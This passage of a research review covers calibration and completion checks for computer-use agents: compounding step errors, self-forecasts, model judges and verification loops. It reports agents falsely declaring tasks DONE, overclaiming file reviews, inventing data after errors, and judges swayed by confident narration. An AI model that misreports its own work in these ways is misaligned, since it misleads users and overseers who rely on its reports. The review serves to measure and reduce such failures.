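For trained scores, Argus supports the diagnosis but does not test the remedy. Untrained ratings were poor in GUI specialists and unpredictable in commercial models, so a developer can't rely on them without checking. We don't yet know whether HyperClick's ratings hold up on a dataset or interface it never trained on. Yang and colleagues add a requirement that the usual measures miss, which is that an agent should rate a right position above a wrong one on the same screen. A fair test would count how often the trained agent does this over a whole benchmark instead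 of a few examples.

There is least evidence on whether agents recognise when to ask or stop, because Argus scores only whether a click hits its target and Yang and colleagues use questions with definite answers. Labels for when to ask can, however, be reused when a developer changes agents. If a user asks for a shirt without naming a colour, the request is unclear whichever agent reads it, so the labels used to train VeriOS remain valid for its successor, unlike labels for whether OS-Atlas can manage a particular click. The new agent still has to recognise unclear requests, and Matsnev's prompt got an agent to do so in one simulated setting but not reliably in another.

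## From confidence in one click to confidence in a whole task

A user who asks an agent to file an expense report cares whether the report gets filed, but most confidence methods rate one action at a time. Small chances of error in single actions compound over a task. If an agent takes ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

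Long tasks also magnify small errors in the ratings. If an agent gets 98% of steps right and rates every step at 99%, its ECE is 0.01. But over 68 steps, the human average for an OS-Omni task, multiplying the ratings gives about a 50% chance of success, while multiplying the true rates gives about 25%.

### Why step ratings don't multiply

The appendix to *OS-Kairos* tries to explain why OS-Atlas, the agent it builds on, finished so few tasks. It assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, and multiplies the steps' success rates to get the task's chance of success. OS-Atlas got 61.36% of steps right, and the test recordings average 5.27 screens, so the predicted completion rate is 0.6136^5.27, or roughly 8%, compared with an actual rate of 14.29%.

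Part of the gap may come from how steps are counted. If the last screen of each recording needs no action, the average task has 4.27 steps and the prediction rises to 12%. But other agents tested on the same tasks also did better than either prediction.

| Agent | Steps right | Predicted, 5.27 steps | Predicted, 4.27 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 61.36% | 8% | 12% | 14.29% |
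| OS-Atlas, fine-tuned | 84.78% | 42% | 49% | 55.90% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 85.83% | 45% | 52% | 62.11% |
| OS-Kairos, with help | 95.90% | 80% | 84% | 88.20% |

The likely reason is that errors cluster in some tasks. If half of all five-step tasks are easy, with 80% of steps right, and half are hard, with 42% right, the average step accuracy is 61%, close to OS-Atlas's. The agent still completes 17% of the tasks, because it finishes about a third of the easy ones. Differences in task length also raise the completion rate.

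The product of the step accuracies can also be too high. On AITZ, the larger set of phone tasks, OS-Kairos got 87.54% of steps right, and tasks averaged 7.4 screens. Multiplying predicts 37% task success, but OS-Kairos completed only 24.51% of tasks. This can happen when most tasks contain one hard step among easy ones. OS-Kairos typed the right text only 72.80% of the time on AITZ, so typing may have been the hard step.

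*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes calibrated step ratings from calibrated task ratings. A task rating is calibrated if, among runs rated r at a given checkpoint, a share r reach the goal. Calibrated step ratings don't guarantee this. Suppose an agent gives every step of its ten-step tasks a calibrated 95%. If all its errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, it completes 95% of them. If no two errors fall in the same task, half of the tasks contain an error and it completes only the other half.

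Simple summaries of the step ratings don't solve this. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines three such summaries, which take the last, lowest or average rating. All three give 95% for the agent above, however long the task is. They may still rank runs usefully, but they need a correction curve before anyone can read them as probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a predictor of task success to the token probabilities of the whole run. Hathidara's text agents avoid the problem by forecasting the eventual outcome, which also removes the need to label single steps as right or wrong.

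Recorded tests also don't show the consequences of an error, because the agent sees the correct next screen whatever it clicked. On a live machine, a mistake affects the steps that follow. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long repetitive tasks, describes an agent that made one planning error while filing expenses and then invented a date and a payment amount. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that the agent EvoCUA-8B took 2.8 times as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones, and that individual steps could look reasonable after a run had already gone wrong.

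### Agents forecasting their own success

An alternative is to ask a model directly how likely the whole task is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software changes that touch about four files on average. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files but couldn't check the answer by running code or tests.

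The team asked for forecasts before, during and after the attempt. Beforehand, the forecaster saw only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it saw the record so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. In a second version of this last condition, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average forecast and then the AUROC.

| Model (tasks solved) | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
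|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but forecast 77% after seeing its finished work. The forecasts were also worse than a constant guess. Guessing each model's average success rate for every task would produce Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, while the models' best forecasts scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

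Forecasts made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work, although the forecaster had less information. The intervals overlap heavily. For Claude, they run from 0.49 to 0.78 for forecasts and from 0.42 to 0.67 for reviews. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, who then stops thinking about how hard the task was. That would explain why all three models showed the same pattern, but 100 tasks are too few to settle the question.

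Forecasts made during an attempt fell as the work went on, by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, ending below its true success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), whereas a useful forecast would fall more in failed attempts. A developer who stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have been as likely to stop a successful attempt as a failing one.

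Asking the reviewer to find bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's forecasts only dropped overall, by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones. A correction curve did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell two to four times as much on failures as on successes, which suggests that the search found real problems, though neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because a later function would drop the new field, and the fix did fail.

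The size of this overconfidence probably won't carry over to GUI agents, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. A forecast of 77% is far too high for a model that solves 22% of its tasks and too low for one that completes 90% of OSWorld-Verified. The weak ranking is more likely to carry over, since a tidy final screen can reassure a reviewer much as a plausible code change does. A code change contains everything the agent altered, while a screenshot shows only part of the machine's state, but many GUI tasks, such as turning on dark mode, have a visible result.

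The kind of feedback an agent gets may also affect how confident it is when wrong. In tests on a small model, *The Confidence Dichotomy* found that an agent trained to search the web was more confident in its wrong answers to one set of questions than the same model answering from memory (0.948 against 0.879 on average). On competition mathematics, an agent trained to run code was less confident in its wrong answers than the same model without code (0.868 against 0.968). For a GUI agent, an error dialog resembles the feedback from running code, while a page that merely looks right is closer to a search result.

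### Another model as the judge

If agents judge their own work poorly, a different model might do better. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five vision-language models a task instruction and the final screenshot from a computer-use agent's run, and each model answered "done" or "not done" and stated its confidence. The researchers compared the answers with the results of the benchmarks' own checking programs. Each cell below shows accuracy, then the Brier score.

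| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91%, 0.058 | 71%, 0.091 | 77%, 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%, 0.063 | 75%, 0.099 | 79%, 0.081 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85%, 0.097 | 69%, 0.142 | 72%, 0.118 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87%, 0.105 | 68%, 0.167 | 73%, 0.141 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82%, 0.112 | 66%, 0.159 | 68%, 0.134 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would presumably judge better. Accuracy also depends on what share of the runs succeeded. If three quarters did, a judge that always answered "done" would score 75%.

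The Brier scores look too good. If a judge answers "done" whenever its confidence in success is above 50%, each wrong answer adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks, so its score there could not be below 0.0725, and the reported score is 0.091. To score that low, GPT-4o would need to state about 90% confidence on its right answers and barely more than 50% on its wrong ones. No untrained rating elsewhere in this field separates right from wrong so cleanly. The judges may have been unusually good at telling when they were wrong, or the scores may have been calculated differently than the paper describes.

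Sumyk and Kosovan also measured how often the judges agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across pairs of judges and was highest for GPT-4o and Claude. On the Windows tasks, their kappa was 0.66. If each judged about half of the runs complete, they gave the same verdict on 83% of tasks, and their accuracies imply that both were wrong on about 18%, compared with about 7% for independent judges. More than a fifth of their shared verdicts would then be mistaken, so a second judge's agreement adds less assurance than it seems to.

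*RUIBench* (2026) compares self-assessment with a second look more directly, using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to operate robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge, given only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same underlying model with an empty context, so the model could often recognise failures from those frames when it wasn't assessing its own work. But a judge that rejected almost every claim would also score well, because these percentages cover only false claims. The code reviewers in the forecasting study also had a fresh context and were still badly overconfident, perhaps because a dropped object is visible in a picture, unlike a bug.

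A judge that reads the agent's account of its work can be misled by the agent's overconfidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of simulated customer-service conversations. Even with the full task specification, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real ones. They tended to accept runs that ended with confident phrases, regardless of what had happened in the database. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, includes a run in which a judge trusted the agent's narration even though the required command never appeared on the screen.

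Judges that see only the last screenshot avoid that problem but miss anything not visible in it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the correct spreadsheet formula but closes the window before saving the file, so the task fails even though every frame looks right.

### Declaring success too early

Han and colleagues counted how failed tasks ended in VLAA-GUI, their system that includes a check on whether a task is complete. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without the check and had up to 100 steps, 105 of its failed tasks (95.5%) ended with the agent choosing DONE, which declares the task complete. With a limit of 15 steps, the share was 53.7%, mainly because the agent often ran out of steps first.

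A DONE claim is weak evidence of success when an agent nearly always makes one. The published percentages imply that even with the check, about 343 of the 361 runs at 100 steps ended in DONE, and 73.5% of those claims were right. The success rate over all runs was about 72%, so a DONE claim barely raised the chance that the task had succeeded.

Agents often fail a task because they miss the final action. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that was asked to save a document as a PDF. It opened the export menu and chose PDF but never clicked the final Save button. A blind user may have only the agent's report to tell them whether the task was done. In another case, an agent created a new spreadsheet tab, then kept creating more because it didn't recognise that it had finished.

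An agent may wrongly report DONE without believing it has completed the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents acting in simulated physical spaces, points out that an agent may misjudge the situation or may use the completion report as its default way to exit. Better confidence estimates would help with misjudgment, but an agent that exits by default may already have a low estimate that doesn't influence what it does.

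In Advani's airline and retail tests, customer-service agents made such claims in 45% to 47% of their failures. The rate was only 3% in the telecom test, where a simulated user could check the result independently, though other differences between the tests may partly explain the drop. In his study of personal-app tasks, the older models made such claims in 75.8% of the failures in which the agent reported a status.

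The closest figures for more recent frontier models come from file-reading tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra misrepresents its capabilities and tools less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that finding doesn't cover whether the model finished the job.

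### Checks before the agent may stop

VLAA-GUI makes the agent justify a claim of completion before the run can end:

1. At the start, the agent turns the instruction into one to three conditions that someone could see on the screen, such as a file name in a folder.
2. At every step, it checks which conditions the screen or the recent history confirms. Exact values must be readable, so a colour that looks right doesn't count.
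3. When every condition holds and the screen has settled, the agent may propose DONE.
4. A separate call to the same model rereads the original instruction, the screen and the recent steps, and accepts or rejects the claim. Its prompt tells it to reject when in doubt.
5. If it rejects, the agent receives the missing evidence as feedback and continues.

In one run, the task was to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. The agent changed one master slide and proposed DONE. The judge refused because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent searched for help, found a second master slide, changed it and proposed DONE again. The judge refused again because the file was still unsaved, and the agent then saved it.

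For Sonnet 4.6 at 100 steps, the check cut false claims from 105 to 91 and raised correct ones from about 240 to 252, so it did more than make the agent less likely to stop. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are less favourable. The table shows each figure without the check and then with it.

| Step limit | Failed tasks ending in a false DONE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38.7% → 13.7% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
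| 50 | 80.2% → 52.6% | 66.0% → 63.1% |
| 100 | 91.9% → 86.2% | 67.3% → 68.8% |

Under tight limits, the check removed many false claims but also lowered the success rate, because it used steps the agent needed for the task. In a separate test on 60 tasks, adding the check to a basic version of the system raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and at least tripled the number of model calls.

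A judge that looks only at the screen will also accept work with errors that don't show there. *VeriCUA* (2026) gives a verifier access to the machine after the agent finishes, including its files and databases. This verifier rejected more false claims of completion than a judge limited to selected observations. The method suits tasks that leave evidence on the user's own machine, but it can't confirm that a website's server processed an order.

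### Low confidence as a cue to reflect

Checking only at the end catches early mistakes too late, and checking after every step is slow and sometimes wrong. *MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence to decide when to check. After the phone agent chooses an action, the system averages the log-probabilities of the one or two tokens that name the action's type, such as "click" or "type". If the average is at or below a threshold θ, a second model call compares the screens before and after the action and reports whether it had the intended effect. Other checks detect repeated actions and review the whole task when the agent declares it finished.

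With θ = −0.001, the system checks an action whenever the model gave that action's type a probability of about 99.9% or less. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, its success rate was 61.6%, compared with 58.6% when it checked every step. The gain came from easy tasks, where success rose from 70.5% to 78.7%. Success on medium and hard tasks fell by two or three points. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding mistaken criticism of correct actions, but the overall gain is only three or four tasks and could also be chance.

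The savings are more convincing. With θ = −0.01, or a probability of about 99%, the system skipped more than 85% of the checks and its success rate fell by less than 1.5 points. Checking at several levels also rescued 18 tasks the agent would otherwise have failed and spoiled four it would have completed.

The trigger uses the probability of the action type, but the position of a click is more likely to be wrong. In the OS-Kairos pilot, OS-Atlas nearly always chose the right type of action, and most of its mistakes were in the position or the text. A model can assign a high probability to clicking while its probabilities for the coordinates are spread out. Using the entropy of the coordinate digits instead, as PACE does, would direct the checks at errors in position.
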